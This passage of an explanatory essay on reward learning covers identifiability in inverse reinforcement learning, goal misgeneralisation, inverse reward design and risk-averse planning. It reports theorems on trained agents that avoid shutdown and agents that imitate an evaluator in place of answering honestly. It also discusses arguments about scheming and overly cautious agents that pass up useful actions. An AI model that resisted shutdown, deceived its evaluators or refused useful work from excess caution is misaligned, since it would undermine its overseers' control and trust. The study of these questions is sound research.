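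*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a more physical example. On a slippery grid, stepping right moves the agent right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. One reward function gives 1 for any move to the right, diagonals included, and −1 for any move to the left. Another could give −1 for a straight move right and 2 for each right-hand diagonal, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. On the slippery floor, both average 1 for stepping right, −1 for stepping left and 0 for stepping up or down. If the floor dries and the agent no longer slips diagonally, it goes right to maximize the first reward, while maximizing the second takes it left.

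They also prove this for any change in the dynamics, however small. Every block of compatible rewards then contains pairs at a distance of 1, the maximum on their scale from 0 to 1.

Changing the discount factor has a similar effect, this time through potential shaping. Suppose γ falls from 0.9 to 0.89 in the example with states A and B, while both columns of rewards stay the same. Under the original reward, going to B and staying there is worth about 8.1, so it is still the best plan from A. Under the shaped reward, the same plan is worth −90 + 89 = −1, and staying in A is better.

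These results show only that such rewards exist in the compatible set, and a learner that prefers small or simple rewards would be unlikely to choose −54 and 56. The dynamics theorem also requires rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, S′-redistribution leaves it unchanged. But in a deterministic environment the current state and action determine the next state, so such a reward can still include any potential-shaping term, and the shaping terms stop cancelling when the dynamics change and the action leads to a different state.

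### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

Everything in the table assumes that the learner knows how the demonstrator's behaviour follows from the reward. If the learner's model of that relationship is wrong (*misspecification*), the compatible set can exclude the intended reward. A strict test of optimality rejected C because of one needless step left. Assuming the wrong discount factor can also exclude the intended reward, even when the demonstrator makes no mistakes. For example, a person with γ = 0.5 might choose between one coin now and three coins two steps later, where each coin is worth 1. The later coins are worth 0.75 to them now, so they take the one coin. A learner that assumes γ = 0.9 values the later coins at 2.43. It can explain the choice only if the near coin is worth at least 2.43 times as much as each of the others, so it rules out the true reward, in which all the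 coins are worth the same.

More data would only make the observer more confident in a wrong answer. For anyone who wants a list of possible proxies, this is worse than ambiguity, which makes the list too long but keeps the right answer on it.

Skalse and Abate work out which errors the standard models tolerate. A model that assumes perfect optimality tolerates none. If the demonstrator takes every action with some probability and the best ones most often, the Boltzmann model still leads to a reward with the right optimal policies in the training environment, even if the demonstrator's mistakes are quite different from those the model predicts. For the reward to rank all policies correctly as well, the demonstrator must follow the Boltzmann formula, though the learner can have the wrong value of β.

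But their main sensitivity result is that any error in the assumed dynamics or discount factor, however small, removes the guarantee that the learned reward is within 0.5 of the true one. Two rewards 0.5 apart are almost unrelated. The result holds for all three standard models (optimal, Boltzmann-rational and a related one that maximises causal entropy). The only exception is that an error in the discount factor doesn't matter in an environment where actions make no difference.

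Small errors in the observed behaviour can also lead to the wrong inferred reward. If a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 gains only 0.001 by choosing left over right, it goes left 50.025% of the time. Under the opposite reward it would go left 49.975% of the time, and telling the two apart takes millions of observations. Skalse and Abate concede that their proof of this result relies on rewards close to zero, which a real demonstrator is unlikely to have, and they suggest setting a minimum size for rewards.

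The theorems describe worst cases, and experimental results are less severe. Chan and colleagues (2021), cited in the same paper, found that wrong models of human behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the models improve. Learning the model of behaviour and the reward together from one stream of data doesn't solve the problem, because a learner that prefers simplicity always has degenerate solutions available, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper by Skalse and Abate (2022), frames the practical question as how much misspecification researchers have to remove before they can trust the result.

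### Estimating the compatible set from limited data

Theorists who want the whole set of rewards under which a demonstrated policy is optimal call it the *feasible set*. It is the compatible set under the behaviour test. For a known environment with one reward per state, Ng and Russell showed in 2000 that it consists of the solutions of a list of linear inequalities. For every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0,

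where R lists the rewards, I is the identity matrix, and P_π and P_a hold the transition probabilities under the demonstrated policy and under action a. In words, taking a once and then returning to the demonstrated policy never pays. Suppose the two-state agent gets r_A on each arrival in A and r_B on each arrival in B, counting a step spent staying as an arrival, and the demonstrator goes to B and stays there. All the inequalities then reduce to r_B ≥ r_A. Half of all possible pairs of rewards fit.

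With limited data, the learner has to estimate both the policy and the probabilities. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) traces the research on how many samples this takes, from a first analysis by Metelli and colleagues in 2021 to a 2023 algorithm that matches the theoretical minimum. Those results apply when the learner can explore the environment. A learner with a fixed batch of data may never see what some actions do, and it can't recover the exact feasible set. Work from 2024 therefore estimates one set inside the feasible set and another that encloses it, and shows that nobody can learn tighter ones from such data. The outer set is safer for finding proxies. It includes many rewards that don't belong, but it keeps every reward the data can't exclude, whereas the inner set may omit the intended one.

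*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) instead looks for a single reward to represent all the compatible ones. If the expert is optimal, estimating this representative correctly requires only finding which states the expert visits and what it does in each. Once the learner has seen all of these, more demonstrations of the same kind add no information. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) applies the feasible-set approach to suboptimal demonstrators, for whom a strict optimality test discards the right reward.

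Better estimates reduce sampling error but not the ambiguity. Even a perfect estimate for the corridor with the coin in cell 5 would contain both C and W.

### Training an agent when two goals fit

The same ambiguity affects an agent trained directly on reward. Friedl and colleagues prove that training in an ambiguous environment may produce an agent that misgeneralises. The proof uses an agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly under all conditions. Because the environment is ambiguous, this agent is also optimal for the intended goal throughout training, so a procedure that may output any agent optimal in training may output this one. If the two goals diverge, meaning that under some other condition every policy that is best for the wrong goal does very badly on the intended one, the agent fails under that condition.

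They apply the lemma to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is to train a capable AI system to report honestly what it believes, including about things its developers can't check. In one of their examples, a human engineer labels code as correct or incorrect, and every label in the training data is right. An agent could learn to say whether the code is correct or whether the engineer would think it is. Those answers differ only for code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

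The impossibility theorem applies to any evaluator who makes mistakes, but only outside the training conditions. If the reward for an answer depends on the evaluator's best guess, and the training strategy is indifferent between all agents that are optimal in training, the strategy may produce an agent that imitates the evaluator instead of an honest one. "Indifferent" here means only that, as far as the developers know, training could produce either agent. The framework also assumes that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables, and that each question asks for the value of one of them. Without these assumptions, honesty would probably be harder to define and to train.

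The theorem rules out only a guarantee, so a strategy could still favour honest agents for some reason other than their answers in training. Friedl and colleagues suggest providing feedback through interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal workings. Developers could also remove the ambiguity by adding cases that would fool the evaluator but whose answers they know by other means, such as code with planted bugs. Adding hard cases with the evaluator's own labels would backfire. A companion theorem shows that if the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, every agent that is optimal in training will imitate the evaluator. That theorem covers only settings with a single decision that affects nothing except the reward.

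A training procedure that favours one goal over others that fit the data equally well may favour the wrong one. The CoinRun agents were strongly biased towards one of two goals that fitted their training equally well, and as a result they ran past the coin.

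## How large the set of compatible rewards is, and what most of its members do

In the corridor, the training labels don't specify the reward for 20 pairs of agent and coin positions. If every reward must be 0 or 1, each of these pairs doubles the number of functions that match the labels, giving 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 functions. With eleven possible values per pair, there would be about 7 × 10²⁰. A video game has far more than 20 unseen screens, so even more functions would match its labels.

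A computer could print the million functions in seconds, but nobody could use the list to predict the reward of an unseen state, because exactly half of the functions give it 1 and half give it 0. Labelling a few more states wouldn't help with the rest, because a label for one state gives no information about the rewards of the others.

The functions divide less evenly by the behaviour they produce. Suppose the coin is in cell 2, the agent starts in cell 3 and γ = 0.9. Only the rewards for arriving in cells 2, 3, 4 and 5 affect what the agent does, and each of the 16 combinations of those rewards is shared by 65,536 functions.

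| Rewards with the coin in cell 2 | Share of functions | Best behaviour from cell 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 3 or cell 4 pays, or both | 12/16 | Walk between cells 3 and 4 forever |
| Neither of those pays, but cell 2 does | 2/16 | Step left to the coin |
| Only cell 5 pays | 1/16 | Walk right to the wall |
| None of the four pays | 1/16 | Anything |

A run ends at the coin or the wall, but an agent can collect the rewards in cells 3 and 4 repeatedly. Walking back and forth between them is worth at least 4.7 in the first row, while walking straight to either end is worth at most 1.9. An agent that picked one of the million functions at random would therefore have a three-in-four chance of never finishing a run, but the CoinRun agents did not walk back and forth like this.

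A usable method therefore has to shrink the set or weight its members unequally. Orseau and colleagues shrank it by allowing only one reward per balloon. The table also suggests that most of the functions favour keeping the run going, so we might expect this of an agent without knowing which reward it has learned.

### The shutdown theorem

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, prove a general result of this kind. They define the *training-compatible goal set* as the reward functions for which the trained agent's action has the highest expected reward in every state visited during training. They assume that the agent learns one function from this set, with all of them equally likely, and then acts optimally for it.

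They put this agent in an unseen state where one action is certain to lead to shutdown. The shutdown state gives its reward once, and then the episode ends. The other actions lead to further unseen states, some of them *recurrent*, meaning that some policy is certain to keep returning to them. Let V be the expected number of visits to a recurrent state, with later visits discounted. If the agent can reach the state in one step and stay there, V = 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 10 for γ = 0.9. V shrinks with distance, but at this γ it stays above 1 for a state up to 22 steps away if the agent can stay there.

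The proof swaps the rewards of shutdown and the recurrent state. If shutdown is strictly the best choice under some reward function, its reward must be more than V times the recurrent state's reward, and since V is above 1, it is the larger of the two. After the swap, the recurrent state yields a return of V times the larger reward, while shutdown yields only the smaller one, so the agent avoids shutdown.

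If n recurrent states have V above 1, each reward function that favours shutdown has n partners that don't, each made by swapping the rewards of shutdown and one of those states. No two functions share a partner, because the recurrent state in the swap now has the highest reward of the n + 1 states, so we can tell which swap to undo. Excluding rewards that leave a tie, such as the all-zero reward, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible rewards therefore avoid shutdown.

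In an example with n = 3 and γ = 0.9, the agent can shut down or walk into room A, B or C and stay there.

| Reward function | Shutdown | A | B | C | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Shut down, for 50 (staying in C brings 30) |
| Shutdown swapped with A | 1 | 50 | 2 | 3 | Stay in A, for 500 |
| Shutdown swapped with B | 2 | 1 | 50 | 3 | Stay in B, for 500 |
| Shutdown swapped with C | 3 | 1 | 2 | 50 | Stay in C, for 500 |

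At least three of the four reward functions avoid shutdown. The true share is usually much higher, because shutdown gives its reward only once, while each room gives its reward ten times. If all four rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, shutdown is the best choice in only one in 4,000 draws. The theorem doesn't predict which room the agent will choose, but the result about shutdown doesn't depend on that.

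### When a swap leaves the set

The proof works only if the swapped function is still compatible with training. Krakovna and Kramar take this to follow immediately, because the rewards of unseen states don't change the rewards received in training. This reasoning holds if compatibility means matching labels, but it can fail under their own test of behaviour, because an agent might have been able to reach the unseen states during training and chosen not to.

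Suppose the trained agent stays at a workbench for a reward of 1 per step, worth 10 in total. It has never opened a door that leads to the choice between shutdown and the three rooms, and going through the door gives no reward in itself. Under a reward function that gives 5 for shutdown and 0 for each room, opening the door and shutting down is worth 4.5, so staying at the workbench is optimal and the function is compatible. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and room A makes opening the door worth 45. The swapped function isn't compatible, because an agent with this reward would have left the workbench during training.

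If unseen rewards can only be 0 or 5, every function that favours a room is excluded in this way, and all the compatible functions that settle the choice favour shutdown. If unseen rewards can take any value from 0 to 20, exactly three-quarters of the compatible functions avoid shutdown. This matches the theorem's minimum but is far below 3,999 in 4,000.

The paper assumes that the agent can't get from the new state back to any training state. The proof also requires the reverse, that no action available in training leads to the states whose rewards the proof swaps. CoinRun meets this condition because the coin stays put within a level, so nothing the agent does in training can bring it to a state with the coin elsewhere.

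### The other assumptions

Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions and ask for work on how likely they are to hold. One is that rewards are never negative, and dropping it can change what the agent does. If shutdown gives a reward of 4 and the rooms give 1, 2 and 3, the agent stays in room C. If 5 is subtracted from every reward, every room gives a negative reward at each step, so the agent shuts down to avoid accumulating them. As in the corridor, adding or subtracting a constant matters because a run can end. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) cites earlier work on an extreme case, where the reward is zero at shutdown and negative everywhere else, and the agent shuts itself down as soon as it can. When shutdown and room rewards are drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, the agent chooses shutdown about one time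 in eight.

The discount factor must also be high. At γ = 0.5, a room the agent can stay in counts towards n only if it is one step away.

Even with finitely many states, it can be unclear what "equally likely" means. David Thorstad (2026) notes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the phrase needs a more careful definition when there are infinitely many reward functions, and one option is to bound and round the rewards. But the rounding affects the result. If rewards can only be 0 or 1, shutdown is optimal for one in 15 of the functions that settle the choice among the three rooms, compared with one in 4,000 if rewards are continuous. The result also depends on how the states are described. If room A has a lamp that the agent can leave on or off, the room becomes two recurrent states, and the guaranteed share rises from 75% to 80% although the lamp has no bearing on shutdown.

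The theorem also requires a large shift between training and deployment, whereas Gunter and colleagues study small shifts. Suppose every policy within ε of optimal shuts down in fewer than N steps on average. In a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of optimal then shuts down in fewer than N + 1 steps on average, unless it "plays dead" by going to a state that closely resembles shutdown but it can leave. An arbitrarily small change to the environment can create such a state. This result requires knowing which reward the agent pursues, so it gives no protection against goal misgeneralisation.

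Finally, the agent has to learn a goal, at least in the sense of acting optimally for some reward. The maze network that went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others is an awkward case. Someone could probably construct a reward that fits its choices after seeing them, but a reward drawn at random from the compatible set would almost never fit them.

### Replacing the uniform draw

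The assumption of equal chances is the weakest. Thorstad asks what a person would do on first coming across an unattended pet albino snake. Most people would walk away, and the number of bad alternatives, such as stealing the snake or frightening children with it, barely affects the odds. But under the uniform draw, the chance of walking away is at most a half and falls with each added alternative. He argues that current AI models learn general features, such as what theft is, and that a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a related objection to the earlier theorems that Krakovna and Kramar built on, which don't model training.

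In ordinary machine learning, counting the functions that fit the training data is a bad way to predict which one a network will learn. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay from the AI Optimists blog, makes this point against Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023). One argument in the report is that many goals could motivate an AI system to behave well in training in order to gain power later, so training may well find one of them. The same reasoning would imply that no network can learn to add, though trained networks do. There are 100 million pairs of numbers below 10,000, and about a thousand worked examples leave the answers to nearly all of them open. Almost every function that fits those examples gets almost every other sum wrong.

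I find this decisive against the uniform draw, but it doesn't show that the features a network learns are the right ones. The CoinRun agents generalised too, but the behaviour that generalised was running to the right. Thorstad's snake example assumes the person has already learned sound moral judgment.

The proof does not require a uniform draw. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) allows any *symmetric* distribution over an agent's goals, meaning one that stays the same when outcomes are swapped, subject to two technical conditions. The swap argument likewise requires only that each function is as likely as its partners. A learner that prefers some functions breaks this symmetry. In the three-room example, if training is k times as likely to produce the original function as each partner, the chance of shutdown within that group of four is k/(k + 3), which is 25% for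 k = 1 and 90% for k = 27. The designers' choices can also shift the odds, and Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) criticises such theorems for assuming almost nothing about those choices.

An alternative to counting functions is to count settings of a network's parameters, in line with the summer-school suggestion about why training finds simple goals. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the volume of parameter space around a network in which its behaviour barely changes. They trained one image classifier normally and another to do well on its training images but badly on a second set. As they had predicted, the second classifier had the smaller volume. They think training is sensitive to volume but probably doesn't sample strictly in proportion to it, and they don't know how close their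 estimates are to the true volumes.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, derive a weighting for reinforcement learning. They study an idealised learner that weights a policy, after n training runs, roughly in proportion to

e^(−nG) · n^(−λ).

G is the policy's regret, the amount by which its average return falls short of the best possible. λ measures complexity and is low when many nearby parameter settings do almost as well. A simple policy with some regret can be favored at first, but a policy with less regret is favored once n is large enough. This pattern appeared in networks trained to find cheese in an 11×11 grid, with the cheese in the top-left corner in 40% of runs and anywhere in the rest. The agents first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner and took the cheese only if it was on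 the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. Average estimates of λ rose from 28 to 126 to 329 across these three stages.

An agent that optimally pursues a perfect proxy has no regret in training, so only the second factor matters, and more data of the same kind strengthens the preference for whichever policy is simpler. If λ is 10 for the wall policy and 12 for the coin policy, the odds in favour of the wall policy after 1,000 runs are about 1,000², or a million to one. It is still unknown how closely ordinary training follows this idealised learner. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) also cautions that simplicity is only one of the biases that networks are likely to have. Measurements of what a particular learner favours would be a better basis for the weights.

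A preference for simplicity doesn't make an agent safe. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) lists shortcut learning, where a network relies on an easy cue instead of the intended one, as a known harm of this preference. Elliott and colleagues suggest that gathering resources may be simpler to represent than a separate policy for every environment, so weighting by simplicity could also favour power-seeking. *Scheming AIs* contains a similar argument: if many different goals would motivate scheming, training has more candidates among which to find a simple one.

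### Estimating the share that would do harm

Someone who can't name the proxy can still choose a situation and ask what share of the compatible rewards would lead to harm there. If w(R) is the weight of reward R, with all weights adding up to 1, the share is

H = Σ_R w(R) · h(R),

where h(R) is 1 if the best policy under R does harm in that situation and 0 otherwise. This doesn't require a complete list. An evaluator can draw rewards at random according to their weights, work out the best policy for each and count the harmful ones. A thousand draws are usually enough to get within about three percentage points.

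The weights are much harder to get right. In the corridor with the coin in cell 2, if missing the coin counts as harm, the share of harmful functions, by weight, from cell 3 is 81% when all 1,048,576 functions have equal weight and ties are not counted as harmful. It is 50% when "reach the coin" and "reach the right wall" are the only candidates and are equally likely, and 90% when the learner favours the wall nine to one. From cell 1, the share is zero with the same two candidates, because the coin lies on the way to the wall.

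A theorem in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) shows how much a guarantee depends on such weights. It concerns a set of theories that each give a probability of harm in a situation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm is at most the largest value, over all the theories, of

(the theory's weight after the data × the harm it predicts) / (δ × the true theory's weight before the data).

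Suppose each possible reward is a theory about the agent, and all of them start with equal weight. A reward that fits every label ends up with at least its starting weight. If even one such reward makes harm certain, the bound is at least 1/δ, which is above 1 and so useless. With δ = 0.1, the bound drops below 1 only if every reward that makes harm certain ends up with less than a tenth of the true reward's starting weight. More labels from the same training states can't achieve this, because they never lower the weight of a reward that matches them all. The weights have to come from knowledge of the learner or of what the designers meant.

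## Inverse reward design: inferring the intended reward from the written one

Designers usually write a reward function with particular situations in mind and adjust it until the agent behaves well there, so its values elsewhere may be accidental. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one, and has the agent interpret that evidence in light of the environments the designers had in mind. The paper calls the written reward the "proxy" reward, but "written reward" is clearer, since the two rewards may match everywhere.

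In the running example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass. Her training maps contain only those kinds of terrain, and she never thinks of lava. A robot that takes her reward literally may drive through any lava it meets.

### How the written reward counts as evidence

The method assumes that a reward is a weighted sum of features. A feature could be the number of grass cells on a route, with a weight of −3 per cell. Alice is more likely to write a particular reward if the behaviour it produces in training is good by her intended standard:

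P(w̃ | w*, M) = exp(β · w*·φ(w̃)) / Z(w*)

- w̃ and w* are the weights in the written and the intended reward.
- M is the training environment.
- φ(w̃) lists the average feature counts when the robot pursues the written reward in M.
- w*·φ(w̃) multiplies each count by its intended weight and adds up the results, which gives the value of that behaviour to Alice.
- β measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. At β = 0 she picks one at random, and at high β she almost always picks one that leads to the best behaviour available.
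- Z(w*), the normalising constant, adds up exp(β · w*·φ) over every reward Alice could have written, so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Bayes' rule then gives each possible intended reward a posterior probability proportional to its prior probability times this likelihood. The result is a candidate set in which each reward is weighted by its posterior probability.

Suppose the training map offers two routes to the target, one over five dirt cells and one over three grass cells. A dirt cell is worth −1 to Alice, and a grass cell is worth either −1 or −3, with equal prior probability. She can write only two rewards, one for each route, and she writes the one that sends the robot along the dirt. Let β = 1. If grass is worth −3, the dirt route returns −5 and the grass route −9, so she would write the dirt-route reward with probability e⁻⁵/(e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁹), or 0.98. If grass is worth −1, the grass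 route returns −3 and the probability is 0.12. The posterior probability that grass is worth −3 is therefore 0.98/(0.98 + 0.12), or 0.89.

The numerator is e⁻⁵ in both cases, so all the information comes from the normalising constant. This constant is hard to compute because Alice could have written infinitely many rewards, and each term in the sum requires solving a planning problem to find out how the robot would behave.

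Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. The first draws a limited number of written rewards at random, plans for each and adds up the results. The sum also includes the behaviour that is best for the candidate under consideration. The second replaces the sum over written rewards with a sum over all possible routes. This is equivalent to assuming that Alice gave β demonstrations of the robot's training behaviour and doing inverse reinforcement learning on them, so the written reward provides no more information about unseen terrain than demonstrations would.

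### Lava and the degree of caution

No route on the training map touches lava, so the lava weight is always multiplied by a count of zero. It therefore affects neither the numerator nor the normalising constant, and if the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight is the same as its prior. This is true whatever value Alice's written reward gives lava.

On a new map, the robot can cross two dirt cells and one lava cell, or take a detour over eight dirt cells, which returns −8. If the written reward gives lava a weight of 0, crossing returns −2, so a robot that maximizes the written reward crosses the lava.

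If the prior for the lava weight is uniform from −10 to 10, its average is also 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward crosses the lava too. Because uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot careful, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a sample of weights from the posterior and choose the route with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. With a weight of −10, crossing returns −12, which is worse than the detour.

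A milder option is to average over the worst fraction of cases, a measure called conditional value at risk. The table gives the value of crossing for three uniform priors.

| Prior for the lava weight | Average of all cases | Average of the worst tenth | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to 3 | −2 | −4.7 | −5 |
| −10 to 10 | −2 | −11 | −12 |
| −30 to 10 | −12 | −30 | −32 |

Since the detour is worth −8, the robot always crosses with the narrowest prior and never crosses with the widest. With the middle prior, it takes the detour if it averages over less than the worst 40% of cases. The method in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) balances expected return against conditional value at risk, and the user sets the degree of risk aversion. If the robot weights the average of all cases and the average of the worst tenth equally, crossing with the middle prior scores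 −6.5, so it crosses.

So the robot avoids lava only if someone chose a prior under which unfamiliar terrain might be bad enough to avoid. The robot can learn from the training data only that lava is unfamiliar.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Suppose a robot must choose between two unfamiliar terrains, X and Y. If it measures every reward relative to X, then X scores 0 under all weights, while Y has a negative worst case, so it picks X. By the same reasoning, it picks Y if it measures relative to Y. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points, and the average feature counts from training worked best. It also helped to take the worst case separately at each step. The sampled weights then need to include one set that gives a low reward to lava and another that gives a low reward to some other terrain, instead of a single set that does both.

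### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a gridworld they call Lavaland. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while 5% of the cells in the test maps were lava. The team compared a robot that maximises the written reward with robots that infer a posterior and plan for the worst case, and measured how often each ran into lava.

In the simplest version, the robot has a separate feature for each type of terrain, including lava. In another, it has two sensors that both identify terrain correctly in training. On the test map, one sensor reads lava as the target and the other reads it as grass. Training doesn't show which sensor the reward should rely on, just as the five-cell corridor doesn't show whether the coin or the wall matters. The robot that ran the inference preferred a target that both sensors recognised. In both versions, it entered lava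 less often than the literal robot.

In the harder versions, the robot sees each cell as 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depends on the terrain, with no feature for lava. Alice wants rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. She can fit a linear function of the 50 numbers to 1,000 examples of these terrains. Many other linear functions would produce the same training behaviour but give lava a low value, so the cautious robot avoids it. This worked about as well as having ready-made terrain features.

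Alternatively, Alice can train a classifier to recognise the three terrains and attach rewards to its output. All the robots did much worse with this setup. The classifier has to label lava as one of the three terrains, and it is fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as a target. The inference also becomes harder because the classifier's output is not a linear function of the 50 numbers.

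### Asking the designer

The agent can also use the posterior to choose what to ask. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) let the agent offer Alice a small set of reward functions, and she picks the one whose behaviour she likes best. Her choice can reveal how she ranks inferior options. In their example, Alice writes a reward for a flight-booking assistant and forgets to penalise overnight flights, because the best flight in training was a daytime one. The assistant then offers her two rewards. With the first it would book a $6 overnight flight, and with the second an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, which suggests she would pay $2 more to avoid flying at night.

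The agent picks the query with the highest expected information gain:

gain = uncertainty about Alice's answer − average uncertainty that would remain if the intended reward were known.

If two equally likely candidates predict opposite answers, the query's information gain is one bit. If Alice would answer at random under either candidate, both terms are one bit, so the gain is zero.

Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers and a million possible intended rewards. Identifying one of a million takes about 20 bits, and a choice among five options provides at most 2.3, so at least nine queries are necessary even if every answer is perfect. After as few as five answers, small random queries led to better behaviour in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design, and choosing the queries actively improved the results further. The method often recovered the intended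 reward completely.

On a map without lava, though, all candidate lava weights predict the same answer to every query, so the gain is always zero. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that they can't infer the weight of a feature absent from training, and suggest actively choosing the environments as well.

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) infers the intended reward for a simulated car that has to merge into another lane. The program looks for the traffic situation that would reduce its uncertainty about the intended reward most, then asks the designer to revise the written reward for that situation. In a study with 14 robotics experts, the resulting rewards led to fewer violations, such as collisions and driving off the road, than rewards revised for situations chosen at random or by difficulty. The program also found near misses that the experts disliked, even though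 they broke none of the test criteria.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets designers write a separate reward for each training environment, then multiplies the likelihoods of those rewards to infer the intended one. In studies with a gridworld and a robot arm, this took people 51.4% less time on average than writing one reward for all the environments, and regret in new environments was 69.8% lower.

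### Learning in batches

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) moves the queries into deployment. The agent collects the environments it encounters into a batch, and the designer answers each query separately for every environment in the batch. The posterior after one batch becomes the prior for the next, and the agent plans cautiously in the meantime.

In simulations on 12×12 grids, active inverse reward design in a single environment came close to the best behaviour after about 50 queries but never fully identified the reward. The batch method identified it after 30 answers with four batches of five environments and five queries per batch. With ten environments per batch, one query was enough, but the designer had to answer it ten times. Asking for one answer for the whole batch reduced the work, but the posterior then failed to converge on a reward.

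Liampas also introduced new features with each batch, and the agent needed about 40 answers to reach the best behaviour. While the agent was still very unsure of the reward, cautious planning almost halved the variance of its return. But the new features were on the agent's list from the start, with a value of zero in all earlier batches. The experiment shows that the agent can learn the weight of a listed feature when that feature first appears, as with lava in the simple version of Lavaland. It doesn't test whether the agent can notice that a feature is missing from the list.

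In both this study and the one by Mindermann and colleagues, all the answers came from a program that knew the true reward. Liampas expects real people to find it hard to judge a reward function by its weights alone, and suggests showing them the routes it would produce.

### When caution blocks useful action

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a risk-averse robot also avoids good things it has never seen, "like a giant pot of gold". With the prior from −10 to 10, crossing the unfamiliar cell is better than the detour whenever the cell's weight is above −6, which is true in 80% of cases. The worst-case robot takes the detour anyway. If the cell's weight is 10, the robot scores 16 points less than it would have by crossing, whereas crossing could score at most 4 points less than the detour.

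Liampas also tried subtracting the variance of the possible rewards from their average. This can be worse than planning for the worst case, because it penalizes uncertainty even when none of the possible rewards is harmful. Suppose the unfamiliar cell is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 20. It can't do any harm, and a worst-case planner crosses it. But the variance is about 33, which lowers the value of crossing from 8 to −25, so a planner that subtracts it takes the detour. Liampas calls this "blindness to success" and warns that a very high variance penalty could even lead an agent to choose a certainly harmful action over a good but uncertain one. In the gridworld, strongly cautious agents tended to stay near the start.

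One reply is to compare each option with what the agent could have achieved. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, minimise the worst-case loss over all compatible rewards. In planning, the loss is how far a choice falls short of the best choice under the same reward. In the example, crossing can lose at most 4 and the detour can lose 16, so a robot that has to pick one route crosses. If lava could be as bad as −100, crossing could lose 94 and the robot would take the detour. Lazzati and Metelli also use the lowest achievable worst-case loss to measure how uninformative the data are. If that loss is more than the designers can tolerate, they need more feedback.

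None of these rules helps much when every option is bad under some candidate reward. In the corridor with the coin in cell 2 and the agent in cell 3, the best route under each reward earns nothing under the other, so the worst case is zero for both routes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential, and a question would help most in cases like this one.

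### What is missing from the feature list

Like the agent-and-device calculation, inverse reward design can find only rewards that its feature list can express, which is why Armstrong excluded feature lists from his request. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if Lavaland described terrain by its red, green and blue values, probably no linear reward would represent the true reward well.

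The version of Lavaland with 50 numbers per cell partly addresses this objection, since nobody had to think of lava in advance. Mindermann and colleagues also inferred rewards with hundreds of terms for interactions between features, although all their queries used simple linear rewards. But when they wrongly assumed that the intended reward was linear too, the posterior became narrow and the agent did badly in new environments. A posterior can therefore be narrow even when the candidate rewards don't include the intended one.

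A designer who notices a missing feature can add it, and He and Dragan show how to recompute the posterior from all the rewards written so far. In *Learning to Be Cautious* (2021), Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues train several neural networks to predict reward and plan for the cases where the predictions are low, so they don't need task-specific safety information. Daniels's doubt about ensembles of reward models applies here too, since the networks may not be diverse enough.

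Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, tested how a feature list affects robustness. They assume that the intended reward has a given correlation with the written one in the situations that a trusted reference policy visits, and train an agent for the worst reward that meets this condition. Situations outside the reference policy's experience, such as lava, can have arbitrarily bad rewards. To prevent excessive caution, they also tried a version that considers only weighted sums of known features. This version was less cautious, but it did worse than before when they evaluated it on features from the true reward that were partly absent in training. The version without a feature list was barely affected.

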